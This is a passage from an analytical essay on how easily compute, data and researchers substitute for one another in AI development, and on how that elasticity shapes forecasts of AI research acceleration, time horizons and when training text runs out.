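Methods of this kind have worked less well on real data. Stewart and Li applied one to Canada from 1961 to 2012, using unusually consistent accounts from a single statistical agency. They found several combinations of elasticity and bias that were each roughly the best fit among similar combinations, and no good way to choose among them. In their view, the Canadian data illustrate the 1978 theorem and don't overcome it. In *Normalized CES supply systems* (2018), Stewart replicated an American study and warned that a best fit close to $\sigma = 1$ is often spurious.

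Whitfill and Wu estimated a single equation with no term for biased progress, which raises the productivity of one input faster than that of the other. Suppose researchers' pay rose by 40% a year relative to the price of compute, an illustrative figure, and everything moved along smooth trends. Inputs that are really complements could then produce their raw-compute estimate of 2.58 only if researchers' productivity grew at least 2.4-fold a year relative to that of compute (own calculation). Biased progress alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a high estimate. Their assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a more serious concern.

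How easily one input can replace another remains an open question even for ordinary workers and machines. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9, but the mean fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two features of method.

### Adding up unlike chips, tokens and people

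So far $K$ and $L$ have been single numbers. A real lab has chips of several generations, text of varying quality, and staff who range from new graduates to people who have run large training projects. Wassily Leontief worked out in 1947 when an economist may replace such a group of inputs with one quantity. For two types of chip, $K_1$ and $K_2$, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L}\left(\frac{\partial F/\partial K_1}{\partial F/\partial K_2}\right) = 0$$

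Old and new chips can be combined into a single measure of compute only if their relative value doesn't depend on how much labour the lab has, or on any other input besides the chips. Economists call this condition separability. Adding the chips up at a fixed rate, such as one new chip for three old ones, also requires that their relative value not depend on how many of each the lab has.

No single index of "quality-adjusted tokens" can be right at every scale, because the relative value of different tokens depends on compute and model size. Large training runs benefit from mediocre documents that small ones should exclude, and the value of a paraphrased token relative to a repeated one changes with the size of the model. Researchers may well be hard to measure for the same reason, since someone with a talent for choosing experiments is presumably worth more in a lab where each experiment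 is expensive.

Large training runs depend mostly on how fast a chip calculates, while text generation often depends on how fast it moves data to and from memory. Chips differ in both, so how many of one chip it takes to match another depends on what the lab uses them for. Many AI chips also perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a lab that lowers its numerical precision can roughly double its FLOP without buying more chips.

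The choice of unit can determine the measured elasticity. Suppose a lab has 1,000 old chips and 100 researchers. A year later it has 500 old chips, 1,000 new ones and 150 researchers, and its spending on compute has risen by 20% relative to its spending on staff. A new chip calculates three times as fast as an old one but moves data only 1.5 times as fast. If there is no biased progress, $\sigma$ is the log change in the mix divided by the log change in relative prices (own calculation).

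| Unit of compute | Units per researcher, before and after | Change in pay relative to the price of a unit | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10 and 10 | -17% | 0 |
| Data movement of one old chip | 10 and 13.3 | +11% | 2.7 |
| Calculating speed of one old chip | 10 and 23.3 | +94% | 1.3 |

Every row describes the same lab with the same bills, but counting chips suggests fixed proportions, while counting operations suggests slightly more flexibility than Cobb-Douglas. If the 50 new researchers are trainees who each do half the work of an experienced colleague, the figure in the last row rises from 23.3 to 28.

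Quality adjustment and biased progress are the same problem. An analyst who counts chips records the faster hardware as higher productivity, $a_K$, while one who counts operations records it as more compute, $K$. Only the product $a_K K$ matters to research, and the data don't show how to divide it between the two. A large quality adjustment also pushes the implied elasticity towards 1, because it magnifies the changes in both the input mix and relative prices, so the 20% shift in spending has little effect on the estimate.

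Whitfill and Wu priced compute in FLOP per dollar, which adjusts for the speed of chips, but they acknowledge that their model treats all labour as alike. Stewart and Li could measure Canadian capital with or without adjusting for quality. Quality-adjusted capital rises relative to output and its price falls, while the unadjusted stock and its price are more stable. They preferred the unadjusted series and noted that it agrees better with the steady growth that theory predicts. The choice is defensible, but the steadiness of the ratio can't count as evidence once the measure with the steadier ratio has been selected.

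Even without separability, two inputs can be added together if their relative price never changes, because a cost-minimising firm then treats them as one, a result due to John Hicks. Experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers meet this condition as long as the same chips can do both jobs. But the combined total then includes the labour of the AI researchers. If a lab with 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips running experiments replaces 100 of the researchers with AI systems that do the same work on 10,000 additional chips, its recorded compute per human researcher rises from 100 chips to 122. This looks like substitution of compute for labour, although the lab has the same amount of labour and runs the same experiments as before. An estimate based on total research compute would therefore be little help in determining whether researchers, human or AI, can replace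 experiments. This is a good reason to measure the two kinds of compute separately, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their model.

Adding up inputs across labs requires still stronger conditions. Franklin Fisher studied these in the 1960s for firms whose output doubles when their inputs double, assuming labour can move to wherever it is most productive. He found that the capital of different firms adds up to a meaningful total only if their production functions differ only in how efficient their capital is. For AI, this would allow one lab to get twice as much out of each chip as another, but not to use a style of research that needs more people per chip. Where there are several kinds of labour, firms facing the same wages must also hire them in the same proportions, which frontier labs, universities and start-ups with few chips surely don't do.

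### From single experiments to the whole industry

Technology that looks rigid in every experiment can look flexible in a lab's accounts. Hendrik Houthakker gave the classic demonstration in 1955. Imagine many production units, each with fixed proportions, so that it needs exactly $k$ of compute and $\ell$ of labour to make one unit of output. A unit operates only if its costs don't exceed the value of what it makes, here set to 1:

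$$rk + w\ell \le 1$$

When compute gets cheaper, compute-hungry units that had been idle start up, and the overall mix shifts although no unit has changed its own. Houthakker assumed that the units' productivities, $1/k$ and $1/\ell$, follow independent Pareto distributions, which have many poor performers and a long tail of excellent ones. If $p$ and $q$ are the exponents of the two distributions, adding up the inputs of all the units that operate gives

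$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{p}{q}\cdot\frac{w}{r}$$

Compute per unit of labour rises in proportion to wages relative to the price of compute, so the ratio of spending on the two inputs stays at $p/q$ whatever the prices are. The industry as a whole is Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma = 1$, even though $\sigma = 0$ in every production unit.

Nobody has to believe in Pareto distributions to use the idea. Oberfield and Raval derived a formula that works with the measured differences between plants:

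$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity within a plant, and $\varepsilon$ measures how readily buyers switch between plants' products. The weight $\chi$ measures how much plants differ in capital intensity. It is the variance of capital's cost share across plants, divided by the largest value that variance could have. If all plants are equally capital-intensive, $\chi$ is 0 and only substitution within plants counts. For American manufacturing in 1987, the estimated elasticity was about 0.5 within plants and 0.7 for the sector, so shifts of business between plants accounted for about a third of all substitution. Epoch AI borrowed the 0.7 for AI research. The sector's elasticity was 0.81 in Chile, 0.84 in Colombia and 1.15 in India. Machines and workers were therefore complements in Chile and Colombia but substitutes in India, partly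 because Indian plants differ more in capital intensity.

The formula also applies to a lab that runs different kinds of project. Suppose half of its budget goes to projects where compute is 90% of the cost and half to projects where it is 30%, and each project needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Then $\chi$ is 0.375. If the lab can substitute the results of one kind of project for those of the other with an elasticity of 2, its overall $\sigma$ is 0.75 (own calculation). If compute were 60% of the cost in every project, $\sigma$ would be 0. Davidson's argument that a lab short of compute can turn to other routes to progress concerns $\chi$ and $\varepsilon$.

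Interviews about a single large experiment and regressions on company budgets may therefore produce different estimates that are both correct. Forecasting how a chip shortage would affect one lab requires that lab's elasticity, while forecasting the effect on the whole field requires a figure that includes the shift of business to labs that use fewer chips.

How easily one input can replace another also depends on how long firms have to adjust. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2016) models firms that choose their technology but find it costly to change. In the model, the elasticity of substitution is always higher in the long run than in the short run. A lab that lost half its chips next week would have to manage with its present methods, but with three years' notice it could develop others.

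### What would identify the elasticity

Oberfield and Raval state that a solution requires changes in input prices that are independent of the bias of technical progress. Price differences between developers could serve this purpose. Google designs its own AI chips and probably pays less for compute than a lab that rents Nvidia's. If both have access to the same methods, their input mixes differ because of prices rather than progress over time. Economists have made such comparisons between factories, and Oberfield and Raval had data on more than 180,000 American plants per census. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu also measured the bias itself, using a panel of Spanish firms, and found that neutral and labour-augmenting progress each raised output by about 2% a year.

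Such comparisons are useful because they draw on actual spending decisions, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and their compute prices partly reflect their own choices. A company may have designed its own chips, for example, because its methods use a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimates may suffer from this kind of bias, and most of their data come from three Western firms. Adding Chinese developers would bring much larger price differences, but it could also inflate the estimates, since Gechert and colleagues found that comparisons across countries tend to give elasticities that are too high.

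The order in which labs make decisions may help identify the proportions. Ackerberg, Hahn and Pan (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification Using Timing and Information Set Assumptions*, show how to use when a firm chose each input, and what it knew at the time, for identification. A lab that ordered its chips a year ago can't have been responding to a discovery it made last month. An economist with dated chip contracts and hiring records could separate the effects of unexpected productivity changes from those of prices. Labs have such records but don't normally publish them.

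Export controls come closer to an experiment. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, for reasons that had little to do with how any lab organises its research. Comparing the mix of staff and chips at Chinese labs before and after, relative to labs elsewhere, would show how they adapted. But the labs could stockpile chips in advance or rent them abroad, and the chips that remained legal differed in kind as well as number, so the problem of units returns. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also changed labs' plans. A ban makes chips scarcer without a matching rise in list prices, so those prices no longer measure what another chip is worth. Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepSeek only for 2023 and 2024, which is too late for a before-and-after comparison.

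A lab could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning compute budgets to its research teams. The size of the budget change would then be critical. The next table shows research effort relative to normal when compute is two thirds of spending and only the compute budget changes (own calculation).

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the compute | A tenth | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
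| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 6.0 |

Halving teams' compute budgets would rule out strictly fixed proportions but could hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2. Research results also vary a great deal by luck. Suppose a team one standard deviation above average achieves 2.7 times as much as an average one. To reliably tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1, an experiment would need about 90 teams with normal budgets and 90 with a tenth as much, or about 6,600 of each if it only halved the budgets (own calculation). A lab that cut 90 teams to a tenth of their compute would lose far more research than the answer is likely to be worth to it. The experiment would also have to give some teams more of both inputs, to separate a low elasticity from the losses caused by researchers duplicating each other's work.

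Whitfill and Wu, Ho and Whitfill, and Besiroglu and colleagues all relied on choices that developers had already made, rather than on compute budgets assigned at random. An experiment with random budgets could be affordable if AI systems did the research, since a lab can run hundreds of copies of the same system on the same problem with different amounts of compute. But it would measure how well AI labour replaces compute on small, well-defined problems, and the result may not apply to human researchers or to frontier research. Whether the teams were human or AI, they would have little time to develop new methods, so the experiment would give a short-run elasticity that is probably too low for a forecast over several years.

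Surveys are much cheaper. A useful one would ask research managers about trade-offs at more than one ratio of chips to researchers. Suppose a manager would give up 100 chips to keep one researcher today, and is then asked what she would give up if she had ten times as many chips per researcher. An answer of 1,000 chips implies $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 implies 0.5, and about 320 implies 2. These questions concern marginal products directly, so the method works even if the lab can't buy what it wants at the going price. A survey can also ask separately about chips for experiments and chips for AI researchers. But managers have never run a lab with ten times the chips per researcher and the same methods, so the second answer is a guess. Forethought's interviews with five researchers are the nearest thing to such a survey. Forethought asked about the overall pace of progress with 900 times the labour,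 so the answers don't separate the elasticity from other reasons for research to slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of figures they would like AI companies to release, including the fractions of research spending that go to staff, data, experimental compute and inference for research. These fractions would give much better cost shares, but the 1978 theorem implies that even perfect data on shares and prices would not identify $\sigma$. The list also includes direct measures of how much AI models contribute to research, which could be more useful because they would help show how fast researchers' productivity is growing. If the gap in productivity growth between researchers and compute were known, $\sigma$ would be the only unknown left in the price equation. In the example with constant cost shares, $\sigma$ would have to be 1 if the measured gap were clearly different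 from 57% a year.

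## How forecasting models build in the input mix

Forecasters looking several years ahead have to assume something about how easily AI developers can replace one research input with another. Some let all inputs grow at the same rate, so the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, drops out of the calculation. Others pick a value for $\sigma$, usually one that economists estimated for workers and machines, and let the input mix change.

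### Halving the growth of compute

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that labs used for research and training also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed.

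In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times algorithmic efficiency $A$. Experimental compute $E$ is the only input that improves algorithms:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \dot{A} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Researchers are missing from the second equation because the model treats chips, not people, as the constraint on research. In the long run, efficiency grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experimental compute, so the growth rate of the horizon is

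$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute. The fixed-proportions step comes next. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$ of the total, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Horizon growth is a constant multiple of $g$, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Slower compute growth means smaller training runs and also fewer experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. With $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, a forecaster who halved the growth of training compute but let algorithms improve at their old pace would expect horizon growth to fall by only 26% (own calculation).

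In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second research input, using a Cobb-Douglas function. If staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45%. If hiring slowed as much as compute, which is plausible because investment pays for both, it would fall by the full 50%. Labour makes little difference because it enters only the algorithmic half of the formula and was already growing more slowly than compute. The appendix uses 0.67 as labour's exponent, although in Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI that was compute's share of research spending. Correcting the exponent to 0.33 changes the result little. With compute growing at 1.3 a year in logarithms, the fall is 47% instead of 43% (own calculation).

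The constant ratio of training to experimental compute matters more. Whitfill and colleagues note that their result would also hold if the ratio changed, provided labs divided compute according to its returns. At $\lambda/\beta = 0.95$, that division would give training about half the compute. But another appendix of the same paper puts training at a tenth of the total, so the result depends on training and experimental compute growing at the same rate.

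Suppose a lab initially uses a tenth of its compute for training runs. If its total compute growth halves, it could keep its training runs growing at the old rate by cutting back on experiments. Horizon growth would then fall by about 28% in the first year, rather than 50%. The lab couldn't do this for long, because training would take up all of its compute after three and a half years (own calculation).

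To test whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, but the line flattened for the largest models. This is partly because Meta trained every Llama 3 model on the same text, so the larger ones saw fewer tokens per parameter. Replacing each model's compute with the amount a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss raised the share explained to 95%. A curve that bends downwards fits better still, at 97%. With that curve, a slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

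The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. These dates are already doubtful, because METR now finds that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019 to 2025. Unless compute growth also sped up by about half, something besides compute has been driving the horizon, and the strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth no longer holds.

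### Elasticities between tasks

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to model AI taking over research gradually. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The share of tasks automated, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for experiments together determine research effort. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute has since grown, and algorithms have improved, faster than he expected. With newer figures for both, the model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

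*GATE* applies the same idea to the whole economy. A hypothetical planner divides investment among chips, research and other capital according to their returns, although adjustment costs prevent sudden changes in the mix. Within AI development, however, effective compute is the only input.

The elasticity in these models measures how easily one *task* can substitute for another, for example whether much more code can make up for a shortage of research ideas. Tadepalli lists values of 0.67 for Davidson's model, 0.61 for *GATE* (with a range of 0.17 to 0.83) and 0.5 for a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. All three draw on elasticity estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy. The table shows what these values imply if AI labour is unlimited and people do only the remaining tasks (own calculation with Tadepalli's formula).

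| Elasticity between tasks | Highest output, half of tasks automated | Highest output, 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (low end of *GATE*) | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 (*GATE*) | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 8.2 | 1,100 |
| 0.83 (high end of *GATE*) | 59 | 760,000 |

The three central values don't differ much when AI can do half the tasks. *GATE*'s range is so wide that it hardly restricts the answer.

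### Coding, experiments and taste

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two elasticities of substitution. The first is between different coding tasks, which are strong complements ($\rho = -2$, so $\sigma$ is a third). The second is between total coding labour and experimental compute, with a median $\rho$ of $-0.155$, or a $\sigma$ of 0.87. Before combining these two inputs, the model raises coding labour to the power 0.5 and compute to the power 0.65, which gives each diminishing returns. This makes the elasticity between the raw quantities slightly higher, between 0.91 and 0.93 (own calculation).

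An elasticity so close to 1 still allows a ceiling on the pace of research, but the ceiling's height is very uncertain. With unlimited coding labour, the 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Varying the weight on compute can produce this range without any uncertainty about $\sigma$. With $\rho$ fixed at its median, a weight of 0.90 gives 2 times the normal pace and a weight of 0.44 gives 201 times (own calculation).

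Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies the result of the second formula, so doubling taste doubles research effort however few chips the lab has. A shortage of compute can, by contrast, stop better coding from speeding up research. The model can therefore produce a runaway acceleration from taste alone, which happens in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. Placing taste outside the formula with the ceiling is also an assumption about substitution, and probably a more important one than the value of $\rho$.

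The model fixes other parts of the mix. It gives training, experiments and coding agents constant shares of compute, and it assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland corrects for some of this by judgement. He moves his median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might run short. He also raises the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because labs with plentiful labour could turn to research that needs less compute. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the model doesn't include that shift.

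In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project relies mainly on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a lab's coding labour, to estimate when AI will be able to do all coding. It gives less weight to revenue and time horizons. Uplift is calculated in the part of the model that adds up people and AI agents, so the forecast date presumably now depends more on how well agents replace programmers.

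### Why σ hardly matters in Tadepalli's simulations

Tadepalli, in October 2026, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and researchers. In his task model, this requires two returns to exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The efficiency return $r_E$ compares the growth of AI labour per chip, $g_{\nu}$, with the growth of research labour, $g_R$. If it is below 1, each doubling of research yields less than a doubling of the AI workforce. The capability return $r_C$ concerns the tasks that only people can do. It depends on $g_h$, the growth rate of the time horizon; $s$, the part of that growth due to software rather than larger training runs; and $k$, which converts a longer horizon into a smaller share of human-only tasks. The central estimates are 1.07 for $r_E$ and 3.45 for $r_C$.

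Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, with $\sigma$ anywhere from 0 to 0.83. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning $\sigma$ would remove 2%.

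This is partly because $\sigma$ appears only in $r_C$, which exceeds 1 in 85% of draws anyway. With the other inputs at their central values, $r_C$ would still be 1.35 at $\sigma = 0$ (own calculation). A $\sigma$ of 1 or more would automatically satisfy the capability condition, but this could raise the 49% only to 56%, the share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds. The 2% also counts only $\sigma$'s own contribution, not its interactions with other inputs.

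The simulations test only whether acceleration eventually sustains itself. The amount of research a lab completes before that point depends heavily on $\sigma$, as the table of ceilings shows.

More importantly, this $\sigma$ is the elasticity between research tasks that people or AI systems perform. The model leaves out experimental compute, so the 2% is not evidence about whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

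A rough calculation suggests that the elasticity Tadepalli left out could decide whether acceleration can last, which the one he included hardly affects. Research labour grew at 0.86 a year in logarithms. If experimental compute counts as a research input with two thirds of the weight, inputs grew at about 1.15, a figure Tadepalli uses only as the top of his range. The efficiency return then drops from 1.07 to 0.80, even if experimental compute keeps growing. If experimental compute is fixed, the return falls to about 0.27 under Cobb-Douglas, and no acceleration can last if labour and experiments are complements. In the least damaging case, better algorithms increase the effective supply of experimental compute as much as that of AI labour, which brings the return back to 0.80 (own calculation).

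Uncertainty about efficiency is partly uncertainty about the input mix. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency's growth rate. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, taken from Gundlach and colleagues, is 0.09 because it counts only improvements whose value doesn't depend on larger training runs. That low estimate deserves attention in a scenario with no new chips. But the simulated spread reflects the uncertainty within each estimate, not the disagreement between them. Its 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulations almost never use a rate as low as 0.09, at which $r_E$ would be 0.10 (own calculation).

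### A threshold from today's elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a $\sigma$ by asking how strongly, at present, better AI increases research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms improve AI. If the product of these three responses exceeds 1, the feedback loop accelerates progress without more staff or chips.

They assume that a 1% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 1%, because both have roughly tripled every year. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, so the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, adopting Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

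To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold uplift (own calculation).

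Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate their uplift, and the uplift applies only to work that people do. If staff account for a third of research effort and experimental compute for the rest, making staff four times as productive raises effort by 2 to 4% per point, for any $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2 (own calculation). The growth rate of efficiency matters more. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed but the 2 to 4% would not.

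Current elasticities are a sensible basis for judging whether acceleration is happening now. They become less reliable as the input mix moves away from today's, because elasticities change with the mix. The next table shows how the labour elasticity of research effort (the percentage rise in effort from 1% more labour) changes when labour grows and experimental compute does not, starting from one third (own calculation).

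| Elasticity of substitution | Today | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 0.33% | 0.30% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.41% | 0.61% | 0.83% |

A lab that passes the threshold today could fail it after its AI workforce has grown tenfold. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a lab could instead go from failing to passing. Cunningham and colleagues call the first case, in which the acceleration is temporary, a growth spurt. In one of their examples, a system needs two algorithms, and AI can reduce the compute used by only one of them. Once that algorithm uses almost no compute, improving it further barely reduces the system's total.

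Research can also become more responsive to better AI for reasons unrelated to $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In another version of their model, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This would keep the input mix closer to today's, so today's elasticities would stay useful for longer.

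### When the elasticity changes the forecast

The table below assumes that compute has two thirds of the weight and gives research effort after three years, relative to today. In the first row (own calculation), compute and staff keep growing at the rates Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year respectively.

| Scenario | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs grow as before | 25 | 32 | 35 |
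| Compute growth halves, staff grows as before | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Compute stops growing, staff grows as before | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Compute growth halves, AI raises labour 1,000-fold | 11 | 37 | 152 |

In the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ makes almost no difference to research effort, because compute then grows at a rate closer to that of staff. A forecaster can leave $\sigma$ out of that calculation without much harm. But if AI multiplies labour a thousandfold, research effort in the same slowdown ranges from 11 to 152, and the forecast depends mostly on the value assumed for $\sigma$.

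Observing an output can also make $\sigma$ unimportant. METR (2026) considers researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code with AI. If they get no more of their other work done, their overall output under a Cobb-Douglas function is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times what it was. With the same quantities, overall output would be 1.8 times what it was at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 3.7 times at $\sigma = 2$ (own calculation).

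But researchers can move their time between coding and other work, and METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* takes this into account. If the two kinds of work are complements, people spend less time coding once it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding by more than eightfold to produce the observed eightfold increase in code. The coding speedup would be about 23-fold at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 5-fold at $\sigma = 2$, yet overall output rises by similar amounts, 2.7-fold and 2.9-fold respectively (own calculation). These results depend mostly on the eightfold figure, and nobody has a comparable figure for a lab with a thousand times today's labour.

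## Forecasts when the best mix changed between training runs

When prices or methods change, a developer can keep the old mix of inputs, and has a reason to change it only if another mix would produce more. So holding the mix fixed can make a forecast of output too low, but never too high, if the budget, prices and technology are right. Holding the mix fixed amounts to assuming that the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is 0.

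Suppose a lab splits its research budget evenly between experimental compute and labour, and AI then makes labour cheaper. The table shows how much research effort the same budget buys, compared with before the price drop (own calculation).

| New price of labour | Mix frozen | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the old price | 1.053 | 1.053 | 1.054 | 1.056 |
| Half | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
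| A tenth | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| A hundredth | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 50 |

If the price of labour falls by 10%, changing the mix makes little difference. If it falls by 99%, a forecast that holds the mix fixed is too low by a factor of 5 under Cobb-Douglas and 25 at $\sigma = 2$.

Forecasts of a single input can be too high or too low. If labour falls to a tenth of its price, a forecast that keeps the input mix fixed predicts that the lab will buy 1.8 times as much of both inputs. At $\sigma = 2$, the lab would actually buy 18 times as much labour and cut its compute by more than 80%. The forecast would then overestimate chip demand by a factor of ten and underestimate the combined research effort from both inputs by a factor of three.

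The same thing happens inside a training run. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes by a factor $r$ and compute stays the same, a forecast that keeps the old ratio misses the demand for tokens by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$. Its error in capability is much smaller, according to the formula for compute lost to a wrong ratio. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, a twofold change in the ratio puts the token forecast off by 41% and the capability forecast off by the equivalent of 4% of compute. A tenfold change puts the token forecast off by a factor of 3.2 and the capability forecast off by the equivalent of a factor of 1.6 in compute.

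A forecaster who simply extends a past trend in capability may still predict too much progress. Part of the trend may come from developers correcting a bad mix, as they did when they abandoned Kaplan's rule, and they can make that gain only once.

### Data demand after the 2022 revision

The choice between Kaplan's exponents and Hoffmann's affects forecasts of data demand much more than forecasts of capability. If compute grows a hundredfold, Kaplan's rule multiplies training tokens by $100^{0.27}$, or about 3.5, and Hoffmann's by $100^{0.5}$, or 10, so the forecasts of growth in data demand differ by a factor of 2.9. The starting levels differ too, because Hoffmann and colleagues recommended far more tokens even at the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. The next table compares forecasts that assume developers follow Kaplan's rule with forecasts that assume they follow Hoffmann's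 (own calculation, with compute growing fivefold a year in the last row).

| | Gopher's compute | 100 times Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, older rule | 0.3 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Training tokens, newer rule | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Error in the token forecast | 4.7-fold | 13-fold |
| Error in the capability forecast, as a multiple of compute | 2.1 | about 7 |
| The same error as a delay | 5 to 6 months | 15 months |

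The figure of 7 is less reliable than the others because it comes from applying the loss formula at an extreme ratio. Still, a forecaster using the older rule would have been off by an order of magnitude on data but by little more than a year on capability.

An order-of-magnitude difference greatly changes forecasts of when text will run out. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and compute grows fivefold a year from Gopher's level, the text would run out after about 16 years under the older rule and about 7 under the newer one (own calculation).

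*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) avoided this error because it was published after the revision and assumed that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute. A footnote misreports the older rule as five times the data for ten times the compute, but this doesn't affect the forecast. Kaplan's exponents give 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, so the footnote seems to have given the parameter figure as the data figure.

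However, the older rule may have influenced their other projection, which extends the historical growth of datasets. Language datasets had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, Kaplan's rule implies 1.5-fold growth in data and Hoffmann's 2- to 2.2-fold (own calculation). The observed rate lies between them, and its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.1, is too wide to show which rule developers had been following. Both projections have high-quality text running out in 2024, within about five months of each other, because the stock is so small relative to current use that the growth rate hardly affects the date.

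### When public text runs out

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains why Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024, moving the date when high-quality text would run out from 2024 to 2028.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock | About 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 to 1,000 trillion) |
| Text that counts as good enough | Roughly half filtered web pages, half books, papers and other curated text | Carefully filtered web text |
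| Passes over the text | One | Several |
| Year in which training uses the whole stock | 2024 (90% interval 2023 to 2025) | 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032) |

Between the two estimates, researchers found that well-filtered web text can outperform curated text. Because web text is much more abundant, this raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. Together these changes explain a 10- to 25-fold increase, most of the roughly 30-fold difference between the estimates. If data demand grows as the square root of compute and compute grows fivefold a year, a 30-fold larger stock lasts about 4.2 years longer (own calculation), which is almost exactly how far the date moved.

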